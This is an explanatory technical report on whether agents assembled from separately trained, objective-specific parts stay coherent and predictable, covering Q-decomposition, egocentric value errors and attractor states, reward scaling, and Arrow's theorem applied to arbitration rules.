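# Can an agent built from objective-specific subpolicies stay coherent and predictable?

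## Agents assembled from parts with their own objectives

An artificial agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective. Designers usually train such a system as one piece, against one measure of success. Sometimes they instead train several components, each for one objective, and add a combination rule that merges their outputs into a single stream of behaviour. A character in a simulated world may have one component for finding food and another for avoiding a predator. A language model may have one for mathematics and another for refusing harmful requests. Different fields call these components modules, subagents, subpolicies or experts. In this report, a part is any component that somebody trained for one objective and that proposes, scores or vetoes actions. The parts and the combination rule together make up a composite agent.

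*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that an agent has only one body, so it must resolve conflicts between its objectives before it acts. How it resolves them affects whether its choices fit together and whether someone who knows its parts can predict what it will do.

### Policy, reward and value

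Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical score. The standard definitions are in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook.

A hypothetical household robot has two modules, one for cleaning and one for keeping quiet. Late one evening, there are crumbs on the kitchen floor and someone is asleep next door. The robot can vacuum now, sweep with a brush, or wait to vacuum until the sleeper gets up.

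A policy is a rule that gives, for every situation, the probability of each action. A reward is a number that arrives after each step. Say the cleaning module receives 10 when the floor becomes clean, while the keep-quiet module receives −6 for a step of vacuuming near a sleeper and −0.5 for a step of sweeping. What a learner tries to maximise is the total over time, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now:

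$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward on the third step is multiplied by 0.81, and a reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

A Q-value is the total discounted reward that a part expects if the robot takes a given action now and follows some stated policy afterwards. Suppose vacuuming cleans the floor in one step, sweeping takes three, and waiting puts off the clean floor to the eighth. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the two modules then arrive at these Q-values:

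| Action | Cleaning module | Keep-quiet module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum now | 10.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |
| Sweep | 8.1 | −1.4 | 6.7 |
| Wait, then vacuum | 4.8 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

A rule that adds the columns selects sweeping, which is neither module's top action. A rule that takes one module's top action at each step will select vacuuming or waiting, but never sweeping. The two robots have identical modules and differ only in the rule, so it makes sense to count the rule as part of the agent.

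The sum also depends on the assumption, used in both columns, that the robot finishes what it starts. If each module instead computed its values as though it alone would control the robot from the next step on, the columns would describe different futures, and adding them could mislead.

### Where the objectives come together

Designers most often combine objectives in the reward, before any training, and then train one policy on the result, so the finished agent has no separate parts for the different objectives. The simplest method is a weighted sum, such as the cleaning reward plus the noise penalty, with a weight on each. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) also lists rules that maximise the lowest of the rewards, or a low quantile of them.

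Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe how an engineer combines several objectives into one reward by trial and error. The engineer picks rewards and penalties, trains the agent, and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. They object that the engineer sees only a few of the possible weightings, and that doubling the weight on, say, power output from a reservoir need not double the power. The engineer must settle trade-offs that someone else should decide, in the reservoir's case perhaps a government. Some preferences also cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, add that when several rewards drive the same update of the same parameters, they compete, and the result can be a compromise that does poorly on every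 one.

The alternative is to keep the parts distinct and combine them at run time. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) introduced a method in which each subagent sends its Q-values for every available action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The robot's third column shows these sums. An arbitrator is any component that decides which part acts or how much each part counts. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes hard selection, where exactly one module acts at each step, from soft selection, where the agent acts on a weighted average of the modules' action probabilities. Averaging probabilities can give a different result from adding values. If each of the robot's modules puts all its probability on its own top action, an equal average makes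 the robot vacuum or wait with equal probability. Sweeping gets no probability because the modules' action probabilities don't show that it was a close second for both.

Language models can be combined in the same way, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that tune several copies of a model, each on one reward, and then choose each token by the highest weighted sum of the copies' scores. A user can change the weights at any time, but all the copies have to run.

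Xie and colleagues also describe a cheaper option, which is to combine the trained networks themselves. If $\theta_i$ stands for all the parameters of the model tuned on reward $i$, the merged model has parameters

$$\theta = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2 + \dots + \lambda_n\theta_n,$$

with coefficients $\lambda_i$ that the designer or the user chooses. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than one of its ingredients. It also leaves no separate outputs to look at: a merged robot has no cleaning module that somebody could query while it works. *Model Merging* (2026) contrasts such a static merge with routing, which picks or weights the components afresh for each input.

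The remaining route is to use critics, which are models that judge outputs against a principle such as "do not wake people". A critic's judgements can feed into the reward during training, in which case the finished agent may not include the critic. A critic can also reject or re-rank another component's proposals at run time, which makes it a part of the agent with something like a veto.

### Three families, and a misleading name

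Modular reinforcement learning is the clearest case of parts with their own objectives, since each module has its own reward and its own learner. The modules usually learn at the same time from the same stream of actions, each using its own reward. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, note that a designer can also train the modules first and hold them fixed while the arbitrator learns. Their arbitrator has its own reward, which need not be related to the modules' rewards. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (2025) includes a similar arrangement, in which a gate learns to use two frozen policies, one for reaching a red goal and one for reaching a blue goal, for the task "red, then blue".

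Most mixture-of-experts models do not belong in this category, because their parts are trained on a shared objective. A mixture-of-experts is a neural network in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The model trained in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), for example, has 128 experts and uses 8 for each token. The experts and the router usually learn together from one loss, which measures how well the whole network predicts the next token. Two smaller terms spread the work across experts and limit the size of the router's scores. None of these terms gives an individual expert its own objective. The prediction loss does not compare experts because, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains, it scores only the route that the router took. Each expert gets better at processing the tokens it receives, which in standard models may be prepositions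 or punctuation marks.

An expert can be usable on its own without having its own objective. Wang and colleagues made all the tokens of a document draw on a shared pool of experts. As a result, groups of experts formed around subjects such as mathematics, and a user could run one group without the rest. They still trained the whole model on next-token prediction.

Some mixture-of-experts models qualify as agents assembled from parts with their own objectives. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) train one expert each for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, join them into one network, then freeze everything except the router and train that on a small sample from every domain. These experts have objectives in a slightly loose sense, because the mathematics and code experts learn partly from a reward for correct answers, whereas the tool-use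 and safety experts only imitate examples. Liang and colleagues' system only partly qualifies. It has one subpolicy per reward, but they all run on the same language model and differ only in a short learned prefix, so training on any one reward also changes the network that the others use.

Each critic's objective is a principle. One general language model can serve as several critics if it receives a different written principle each time, so critics need not be separate networks.

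| Family | Own objective for each part? | Separate training? | Where the combination rule sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular reinforcement learning | Yes, one reward per module | Separate learners, often on shared experience | In an arbitrator, at run time |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts | No, one loss for the whole | No | In routers that learn together with the experts |
| Separately trained experts | Yes, a reward or a set of examples per expert | Yes, though some layers may be shared | In a router trained last, in summed token scores, or in averaged weights |
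| Critics | Yes, one principle per critic | Varies; one model can serve as several | In the training reward, or in a check at run time |

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of modular networks, separates the combination rule into routing, which selects the active modules, and aggregation, which merges their outputs. A designer can fix either one by hand or have the system learn it. A learned rule is also shaped by training, so it can go wrong in ways unrelated to the parts.

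### Coherence, predictability and emergent goals

An agent is coherent if its choices fit one consistent ranking of the options. Predictability is how well a specified observer can forecast the whole agent's behaviour from specified information about its parts or its past. An emergent goal is an outcome that the whole agent pursues flexibly as circumstances change, although nobody trained any part to pursue it.

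These come apart quite easily. The robot that adds Q-values is coherent in the kitchen, since it ranks sweeping over waiting and waiting over vacuuming and sticks to that. An observer who knows only each module's top action will still forecast it wrongly every time, and one who has the full table of values will forecast it perfectly. Now replace the sum with a clock that gives the cleaning module control in even minutes and the keep-quiet module control in odd ones. The robot gets the vacuum cleaner out, puts it away, gets it out again. Anybody with a watch can predict this, yet no single ranking of "vacuum" and "wait" fits it. (A ranking that treats vacuuming at 22:04 and vacuuming at 22:05 as different options does fit, so a claim of coherence means little until someone says how finely it divides the options.)

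Neither robot has an emergent goal so far. But suppose the adding robot starts shutting the kitchen door at night, which no reward mentions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how psychologists tell goals from habits. They move the water in a maze and see whether a rat still heads for the old place. If the rat stops doing so after only a little training, that is evidence of a goal. Somebody could test the robot in a similar way by propping the door open. If it bumps against the door and returns to its dock, a habit explains its behavior. If it drags a laundry basket into the doorway, and tries something else once the basket is gone, then keeping people out of the kitchen starts to look like a goal. That goal might serve both modules well, which the definition allows, because an empty kitchen collects no crumbs. Such a robot could be coherent and still surprise an owner who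 had studied both modules.

### Why designers want separate parts

The oldest reason for building an agent this way is that small problems are easier to learn. Simpkins and Isbell illustrate this with a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a five-by-five grid. Rabbit, food and wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner faces $25^3 = 15{,}625$ situations. A food module can ignore the wolf and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each faces only $25^2 = 625$. The arbitrator, which chooses between the modules, may undo much of this reduction. If it has to see the whole grid, it faces all 15,625 situations again, and its table of values is half the size of a single learner's only because it chooses between two modules instead of four moves.

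Dulberg and colleagues suggest a less obvious benefit for learning. While one module dominates, the others learn from situations that their own values would never have led to, so the agent doesn't need to make deliberately random moves.

Designers also want replaceable parts. A developer who trains on all domains together must reprocess all of them to improve one. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the total amount of training therefore grows with the square of the number of domains, but only linearly with separate experts. Simpkins and Isbell want modules written by different programmers to work together unmodified, as in software engineering. This requires a combination rule that doesn't depend on the programmers using the same reward scale. *Lever* (2026) keeps a library of finished policies and builds new ones from their Q-values when given a new mix of objectives. Replacing one part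 can still affect others. In Morrison and colleagues' design, the router needs retraining after an upgrade, and the experts share attention layers whose parameters are averaged over all the experts' training runs, so a new expert can change layers that the old ones depend on.

Building an agent from parts might also let people check each part alone. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it smashed a vase. If the robot has one merged reward, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its expected value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute the estimate about the dog, or accept it and dispute the trade-off.

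This is probably the advantage that matters most for safety, but it only helps explain a decision after the fact, which is easier than vouching for a module in advance. The dragging that Dulberg and colleagues count as a benefit for learning makes testing harder, because a module that runs alone visits only the situations its own choices lead to. When the keep-quiet module is tested by itself, the robot stays at its dock all night, and the tester learns nothing about the values the module gives in a half-swept kitchen with a brush in the robot's hand.

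## Why combining behaviours differs from combining goals

The best behaviour for two goals together is often not a blend of the best behaviours for each. *The syntax and semantics of goals* illustrates this with a rat and three pieces of cheese, one big and two small. If the rat's goal is to reach the big cheese and the small blue one, its best path bends towards the blue cheese on the way. If the goal is the big cheese and the small pink one, the path bends towards the pink. Averaging the two paths can send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. A rat whose goal was to get all three would make a detour to each. If $\pi^*_A$ is the best policy for goal A and $\oplus$ stands for combining, then in general

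$$\pi^*_A \oplus \pi^*_B \neq \pi^*_{A \oplus B}.$$

Each path was optimal for its own goal, so studying the paths one at a time would not have turned up a fault.

Adding Q-values can find a compromise that averaging misses, as it did for the household robot. But every Q-value includes a forecast of what the agent will do afterwards, and a wrong forecast can also lead the agent to choose a bad action.

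### Adding values, and whose future they describe

In Q-decomposition, the 2003 method by Russell and Zimdars that adds up the parts' Q-values, each part updates its values after every step from its own reward. Everything depends on how it does so. Suppose the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, part $j$ received reward $r_j$, and the agent is now in situation $s'$. A part that uses the learning rule called Sarsa moves its old value towards

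$$r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s', a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the arbitrator actually selects next. A part that uses Q-learning moves its old value towards

$$r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s', a'),$$

which is correct only if the part itself will choose the next action, and every action after that.

Russell and Zimdars found that parts trained with Sarsa reach the jointly optimal policy and that parts trained with Q-learning generally do not. Sarsa's target contains no maximum, so the parts' targets sum to the target of a single Sarsa learner whose reward is the sum of the parts' rewards. The arbitrator acts on that learner's values, and the learner finds the optimal policy if it keeps trying every action and gradually stops acting at random. This equivalence requires the parts to share a discount factor and a learning rate. Adding their rewards must also make sense, which is a separate problem.

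The household robot shows what goes wrong with Q-learning. Its earlier table assumed that the robot finishes what it starts, and sweeping won with 6.7. If each module instead assumes that it will be in charge from the next step on, the values are:

| Next step | Cleaning module | Keep-quiet module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 10.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |
| Sweep one stroke | 9.0 | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 9.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |

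The cleaning module gives waiting a value of 9.0 because, on its own, it would vacuum one step later. The keep-quiet module gives waiting a value of 0 because, on its own, it would never make a noise. One robot can't both vacuum at the next step and stay quiet. The robot chooses to wait, and because the values are the same at the next step, it keeps waiting until the sleeper gets up. The actual value of waiting that long is 4.8.

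Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, give a two-step example with two equally important kinds of juice. The left path leads to the most of one juice and the right path to the most of the other. The true values are 3.5 for the left path and 4.5 for the right. Two Q-learning parts give each path a combined value of 5, which is more than either can deliver, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better one.

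### How standing still can score highest

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the general form of this error. They call the parts advisors, and they call an advisor egocentric if it computes its values as though it will be in control. Adding the values of several egocentric parts, and leaving out any weights, gives

$$\sum_j Q_j(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_j \max_{a'} Q_j(x',a')\Big],$$

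where $x$ is the current situation, $x'$ the next one and $r$ the total reward. An agent that maximised the total reward would need values that satisfy

$$Q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a')\Big], \qquad Q = \sum_j Q_j.$$

The first equation chooses the best next action for each part separately and adds up the results, while the second chooses one action for all the parts. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, and the two are equal only if some action is best for all the parts at once. Any error is therefore an overestimate, so the agent overrates situations in which its parts disagree and tends to seek them out.

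In the worst case it stays there. Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if

$$\max_a \sum_j Q_j(x,a) < \gamma \sum_j \max_a Q_j(x,a).$$

The left side is the score of the best action actually available, and the right side is the score of an action that changes nothing and brings no reward. When the inequality holds, the agent will stay put if it can.

Their simplest example has two goals and three actions: stay, go to the first goal, or go to the second. Reaching either goal ends the episode. Let each goal be worth 1 and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Going to either goal scores 1, because one part gets 1 and the other gets 0. Staying scores $0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$, because each part's value is calculated as if the agent will reach that part's goal on the next step. Either part alone would take the agent straight to its goal, but the combined agent stays. Since the next step is the same, it stays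 forever and receives no reward.

The agent gets stuck like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't decide between food and water, but for a different reason. The donkey faces a tie, which a coin toss would break, whereas the agent scores staying at 1.8 and going to either goal at 1. Unequal goals don't necessarily fix this. With rewards of 1 and 3, the agent still stays whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.75.

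If the parts learned with Sarsa, the agent would eventually stop staying where it is. Suppose they started from the same inflated values and the agent stayed. With a learning rate of 1, each update would multiply the value of staying by 0.9, because staying is what the agent actually did next. After six updates, the total value of staying would have fallen from 1.8 to 0.96, and the agent would go to one of the goals instead.

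The second example has no special action for staying. An agent on a grid has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit is worth 1 and has its own part. If the agent walks into the wall, it doesn't move, and each part expects its fruit one step later than before, so the total is

$$3\gamma^2 = 3 \times 0.81 = 2.43.$$

If the agent moves towards one fruit, that fruit comes closer but the other two are now three steps away:

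$$\gamma + 2\gamma^3 = 0.9 + 2 \times 0.729 = 2.358.$$

The agent keeps walking into the wall. The gap between its two totals is small, but it has the same sign for every discount factor between 0.5 and 1. Both totals are higher than any behaviour could achieve. Collecting the fruits one after another would be worth about 1.88, since the agent would reach the second fruit on the sixth step and the third on the tenth.

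An agent can also be stuck while moving. If a group of similar states all satisfy the inequality, the agent may wander among them without ever finishing a task. An observer might well think this behaviour is purposeful, though that wouldn't settle whether it amounts to a goal. But an attractor does no lasting harm if every available action leads out of it.

### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest fix is to lower the discount factor. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state cannot be an attractor if the agent can undo every action, no reward is negative, and $\gamma$ is at most $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions. With four moves the limit is one third, but in practice it rises to one half, because the agent also needs some action that keeps it where it is, such as walking into a wall. Lowering the discount factor also makes the agent short-sighted. A reward that arrives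 on the tenth step counts for 39% of its size with $\gamma = 0.9$, and for 0.03% with $\gamma = 0.4$.

A second way to avoid attractors is to use only parts for which no action is worse than waiting a turn. Laroche and colleagues call such parts progressive. If every part is progressive, there are no attractors at any discount factor. Some scheduling problems qualify, because work on one job merely delays the others. Navigation does not, because a step towards one place is usually a step away from another, which is worse than standing still for the part that seeks the other place. Even without attractors, the agent's policy may not be optimal.

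The third remedy replaces the maximum with an average, so each part values actions as if all future actions will be random. The parts' averages sum to the average for the whole agent, which rules out attractors. In the two-goal example, staying would score 0.86 and either goal would still score 1. But these parts, which Laroche and colleagues call agnostic, greatly overestimate danger. An agent built from them would avoid a bridge, because someone taking random steps on it would probably fall off. The agent is guaranteed only to do better than a random one.

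The last remedy is for each part to predict what the whole agent will do and base its value estimates on that. Laroche and colleagues call this empathic planning, and it works on the same principle as Sarsa. They prove that it leads to the globally optimal policy if every part has access to the full state. But most designers split a task so that each part can ignore most of the state. A part that has access only to the agent's position and one fruit can't predict that the agent will turn back because of a ghost. Its prediction is then a guess, and there is no proof that learning will converge.

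This remedy also gives up some of the independence that makes separate parts attractive. If a part's values are estimated for the whole agent's behaviour, they depend on all the other parts, so replacing one part makes the others' values out of date. An egocentric part's values describe a future that will probably not happen, but they stay the same when the designer adds or replaces other parts.

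### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared these options in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and at the start of each game every position except Pac-Boy's own has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, and touching either of the two randomly moving ghosts loses 10. A game ends when the fruit runs out or after 300 steps. The whole game has about $10^{28}$ states. The modular agent has one part for each possible fruit, which must learn about 76 states, and one for each ghost, which must learn about 5,776 states. About 40 parts are active when a game begins, and the arbitrator adds their values.

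Training ran for 50 rounds of 20,000 steps, with 80 test games after each round. A perfect player would average 37.5 points and a random one about −80.

With egocentric parts and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stopped. It moved when a ghost came too close, and it dodged ghosts perfectly, but it scored barely better than a simple single learner. The same parts with a discount factor of 0.4 played almost optimally. Going for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze, so short-sightedness did little harm.

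Parts that assumed random future actions did fairly well but rarely finished a game, because even distant ghosts kept Pac-Boy away from the last fruits. With a discount factor of 0.9, parts that predicted the whole agent's policy came close to optimal within ten rounds, despite the missing guarantee. They took about 20 more turns to finish a game than the short-sighted parts.

The ranking changed when the experimenters added random noise to every part's reward. With a discount factor of 0.4, the value of a distant fruit is so small that the noise obscures it. The predictive parts did better even when their noise had 100 times the variance.

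These results date from 2017, when the main single-network competitor, a DQN (a neural network trained by Q-learning), was already two years old. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a single learner would do today. The stalled Pac-Boy is stronger evidence because the arithmetic predicts the stall, and better hardware wouldn't change the arithmetic.

### Newer ways of fitting parts together

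Sarsa's guarantee assumes that the arbitrator's priorities stay fixed. Mahajan and Seymour point out that when priorities change, the values learned by Sarsa parts drift. If one juice matters most for a while, the agent's behaviour shifts towards it, and the part for the other juice learns how much of its own juice that behaviour brings in. This forecast is correct, but when the priorities change back, the values the agent needs have deteriorated and it must relearn them. Q-learning parts keep stable values, but those values, unlike Sarsa's, don't add up correctly.

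Their own proposal changes both the learning rule and the combination rule. Each part pays a penalty for deviating from a default policy, which turns the hard maximum in its update into a smooth one. The agent then combines the parts' values with the same kind of smooth maximum,

$$Q(s,a) = \tau \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{Q_i(s,a)/\tau},$$

where the weights $w_i$ express the current priorities and $\tau$ sets how smooth the maximum is. For a class of problems called linear Markov decision processes, they give a theorem that this combination is exactly optimal. In a simulated four-room grid with three goals, where the priority moved to another goal every 1,000 episodes, it collected more reward than the Sarsa and Q-learning versions did.

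The combined values are optimal, but for a reward that is itself a smooth maximum of the separate rewards. When $\tau$ is small, each action's reward is roughly the highest that any component assigns it. This suits an agent that needs any one of several things, but not the household robot. Vacuuming scores 10 with one module and −6 with the other, so the maximum is 10 and the robot vacuums next to the sleeper. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their rule optimises something different from a weighted sum, and that it can fit human choices badly when people are explicitly trying to maximise a weighted sum. They also simulated adding the softened values, which is only approximately optimal but still did better than adding ordinary Q-learning values.

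Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, make the parts take account of each other during training. One part learns from rewards and the other from punishments. Each has an objective of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r_t - \tfrac{1}{\eta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_c)\Big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the part's policy $\pi$ is from a policy $\pi_c$ supplied by its companion. A small $\eta$ ties the parts closely together and a large one leaves them nearly independent.

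Wang and Uchibe tested this on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes, with 5 points for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision, and averaged the results over five runs. Compared with a system whose two parts learned independently, the coupled parts produced routes of similar length and steadier collision rates, though they learned a little more slowly at first. The comparison probably favours the coupled system somewhat, because Wang and Uchibe tuned its settings for these experiments but took the other system's settings from an earlier paper.

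The coupling also caused a problem early in training, when each part learns from a companion that has learned little so far. In grid experiments, the reward part quickly became overconfident in its shortcuts, and the punishment part then failed to learn properly about the obstacles beside them. Mixing some randomness into the companion's policy fixed this.

### Where separate learners do better

Even so, a single learner is not necessarily the better choice. Dulberg and colleagues gave a simulated animal four bodily needs, each with its own resource on a grid. Each need started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and drained by 0.004 per step. The animal had to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps. One version used a single network whose reward measured progress on all four needs together. The other added up the Q-values of four smaller networks, one per need, which together had about as many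 parameters as the single network.

The single network did well only after a carefully chosen period of random exploration. When the experimenters cut the initial exploration period to a single step, the modular agent, with its four networks, still performed as well as the best single network or better.

Halfway through the run, the experimenters fixed one need at 20, a level neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three needs steady, whereas the single network's control of them deteriorated without clear recovery. This looks like strong evidence for separate parts, but the reward formula may explain much of it. The single network's reward is the reduction in

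$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^4},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance of need $i$ from its target. If one need is off by 1 and the rest are on target, correcting it earns 1. With another need stuck 15 away from its target, the same correction earns $\sqrt{15^4+1} - 15^2$, or about 0.002. In the modular agent it still earns 1. A single network that was trained on the plain sum of squared distances would not have lost its signal in this way. The experiment shows that merging rewards carelessly is risky, but it can't separate that risk from the effect of having one network.

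The modular agent in Dulberg and colleagues' 2022 experiments used Q-learning parts, the kind that can get stuck, and it started in the middle of four resources. Its discount factor of 0.5 may well have kept it from getting stuck. This value is exactly the practical limit for four moves, although the proof doesn't strictly apply because needs produce negative rewards as they drain. Dulberg and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the single network best, so their experiments don't show how the modular agent would have done with a longer horizon.

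The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), covers a wider range of environments. It confirms that modular agents explore better and do better in changing surroundings, and also finds that they cope better as the number of conflicting needs grows. It attributes these benefits partly to exploration and partly to more efficient representations.

Some of the benefit may come from a modular structure alone, without separate objectives. Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, trained a controller with four modules (stabilise, avoid, approach and explore) to find food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. All the modules learn from one shared reward, so they can't conflict the way egocentric parts do. Over six runs, the modular controller averaged −2,799 points, against −3,778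 for a single network with memory and −4,728 for one without. The difference between the modular controller and the network with memory is only about two standard errors, and the modular controller's results varied more from run to run.

Another explanation from Laroche and colleagues is that the wrong values can be easier to learn than the right ones. They trained identical networks to predict different quantities for an agent that collects five fruits on a five-by-five grid. One network learned the true optimal return, which depends on the best order for visiting the fruits, while another learned the egocentric total, which needs only the distance to each fruit. Perfect knowledge of the true return would have produced much better play, but with only 1,000 training examples, the network that learned the egocentric total played better. It improved faster still when it predicted each fruit's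 value separately. The advantage shrank greatly as the discount factor approached 1 and the attractors reappeared.

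## Comparing the parts' preferences and choosing an arbitrator

Even if every part forecasts the future correctly, adding their Q-values makes sense only if one point is worth the same in each part. Training each part separately doesn't ensure this. If a programmer multiplies all of a part's rewards by ten, its Q-values grow tenfold, but it still ranks the actions in the same order, so it behaves the same when it acts alone.

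Rescaling one module's values does, however, change the sum, and can change which action wins. The household robot swept because sweeping had the highest total, 6.7. If the cleaning module's values were ten times as large, vacuuming would win with 94. If the keep-quiet module's values were ten times as large, sweeping would fall to −5.9 and waiting would win with 4.8. Sweeping wins only if the keep-quiet module's values are multiplied by a factor between about 0.41 and 2.36.

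Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, works through a case where the choice of scale is fatal. A rabbit has a wolf immediately to its right and food just beyond the wolf. The food module gives 0.8 to moving right and 0.62 to moving left, while the wolf module gives −0.4 and 0.95. The totals are 0.4 and 1.57, so the rabbit moves away. If the food module's rewards are ten times as large, the totals become 7.6 and 7.15, and the rabbit runs into the wolf. (The dissertation prints 0.72 instead of 0.62, a slip that doesn't affect the outcome.)

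Earlier modular agents mostly avoided this problem because, as Simpkins and Isbell point out, a single team wrote all the modules and chose their rewards together. Programmers who work separately have no reason to choose the same reward scale.

Developers who train one language model on several rewards have a similar problem, even without separate modules. A common method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and compares the total with the group's average. It then divides the difference by the spread of the totals, which determines how strongly the model learns from that group. In a three-reward example in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), one reward makes up 91.1% of the variance behind that spread, largely because its numbers are bigger. The paper's correction replaces the variance with a term that depends only on how the rewards correlate.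 Across four model sizes, it raised average scores on coding benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points. But Hu and colleagues still decide by hand how much each reward should matter, with a weight of 0.60 for passing every test and 0.20 for speed. *SAW* (2026) rescales each reward before adding them up, because answers with different mixes of rewards can otherwise produce the same learning signal.

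### Five requirements that conflict

It would be convenient to have a combination rule that ignores the modules' scales altogether. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that no fully satisfactory rule of this kind exists. They treated the modules as voters and the actions as candidates, and applied a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining voters' rankings. As Simpkins and Isbell present the argument, a good rule should have five properties:

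1. Universality: it works for any possible set of modules.
2. Unanimity: if every module ranks one action first, the agent takes that action.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the agent ranks two actions depends only on how the modules value those two, and not on any other action.
4. Scale invariance: rescaling one module's Q-values never changes the agent's choice.
5. No dictator: no single module always gets its way.

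With three or more actions, no rule has all five. The argument also assumes that the rule ranks the actions, possibly with ties but without cycles. This list leaves that assumption out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it as a separate condition. Without it, a majority vote on each pair of actions would have all five.

Suppose the rabbit has a third module, for finding a mate, and can go to a patch of clover, a hedge or its burrow. The clover has the most food and the burrow has none. The burrow is the safest, and the hedge is the most dangerous because a wolf can hide behind it. Other rabbits live near the hedge and never visit the clover.

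| Module | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Clover | Hedge | Burrow |
| Wolf | Burrow | Clover | Hedge |
| Mate | Hedge | Burrow | Clover |

Clover beats the hedge by two votes to one, the hedge beats the burrow by two to one, and the burrow beats clover by two to one. Each module's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the arbitrator compares clover with the hedge first and then puts the winner against the burrow, the rabbit goes to the burrow. If it starts with the hedge and the burrow, the rabbit goes to the clover.

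The proof shows that every other rule fails on the same kind of disagreement. Independence means that a rule comparing two actions can use only the two numbers each module assigns them. If a programmer may shift a module's zero point as well as multiply its values by a positive number, those two numbers can become any other two in the same order, so 10 and 8.1 can become 1 and 0. The rule can then use only which of the two actions each module ranks higher.

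Now suppose the rule lets the food and wolf modules together outvote the mate module, so it ranks clover above the hedge. If it also ranks the burrow above the hedge, the wolf module wins alone, since both other modules rank the hedge higher. If it doesn't, the burrow must be below clover, and the food module wins alone, since both other modules rank the burrow above clover. Either way, one module has beaten the other two, and independence requires the same result whenever the modules split that way over that pair. A similar argument extends the winning module's power to every other pair, which makes it a dictator.

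The argument works for any number of modules. Unanimity guarantees that all the modules together can prevail. The same construction shows that any group of two or more modules that can prevail contains a smaller group that can too. Repeating this step leaves a single module that can prevail.

### Which requirement to give up

A designer who already has the finished modules may not need universality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow wanted a procedure that people could choose before they knew anyone's preferences. It also reports the philosopher Susan Hurley's argument that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral criteria, because a criterion's ranking of the options cannot change the way a person's can. The same seems true of a module that has stopped learning. But even a fixed module ranks the actions differently in different situations, so a few modules can disagree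 in many ways over a day's work.

Universality is easier to give up if the modules' disagreements follow a simple pattern. Suppose the robot's actions lie on a line from quiet to loud, and each module has a favourite point and values actions less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of modules, majority voting then never produces a cycle, and the winner is the median module's favourite. The rabbit's three places can't lie on such a line, because each of them is some module's worst option. A designer who relies on this pattern also has to check it again whenever somebody adds a module, which defeats much of the purpose of reusable modules.

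Agreement among the parts means less when their forecasts are wrong, although hardly anyone wants to give up unanimity. When each of the robot's two modules assumed that it would be in control from the next step on, neither valued a brush stroke above waiting, even though sweeping was the better plan.

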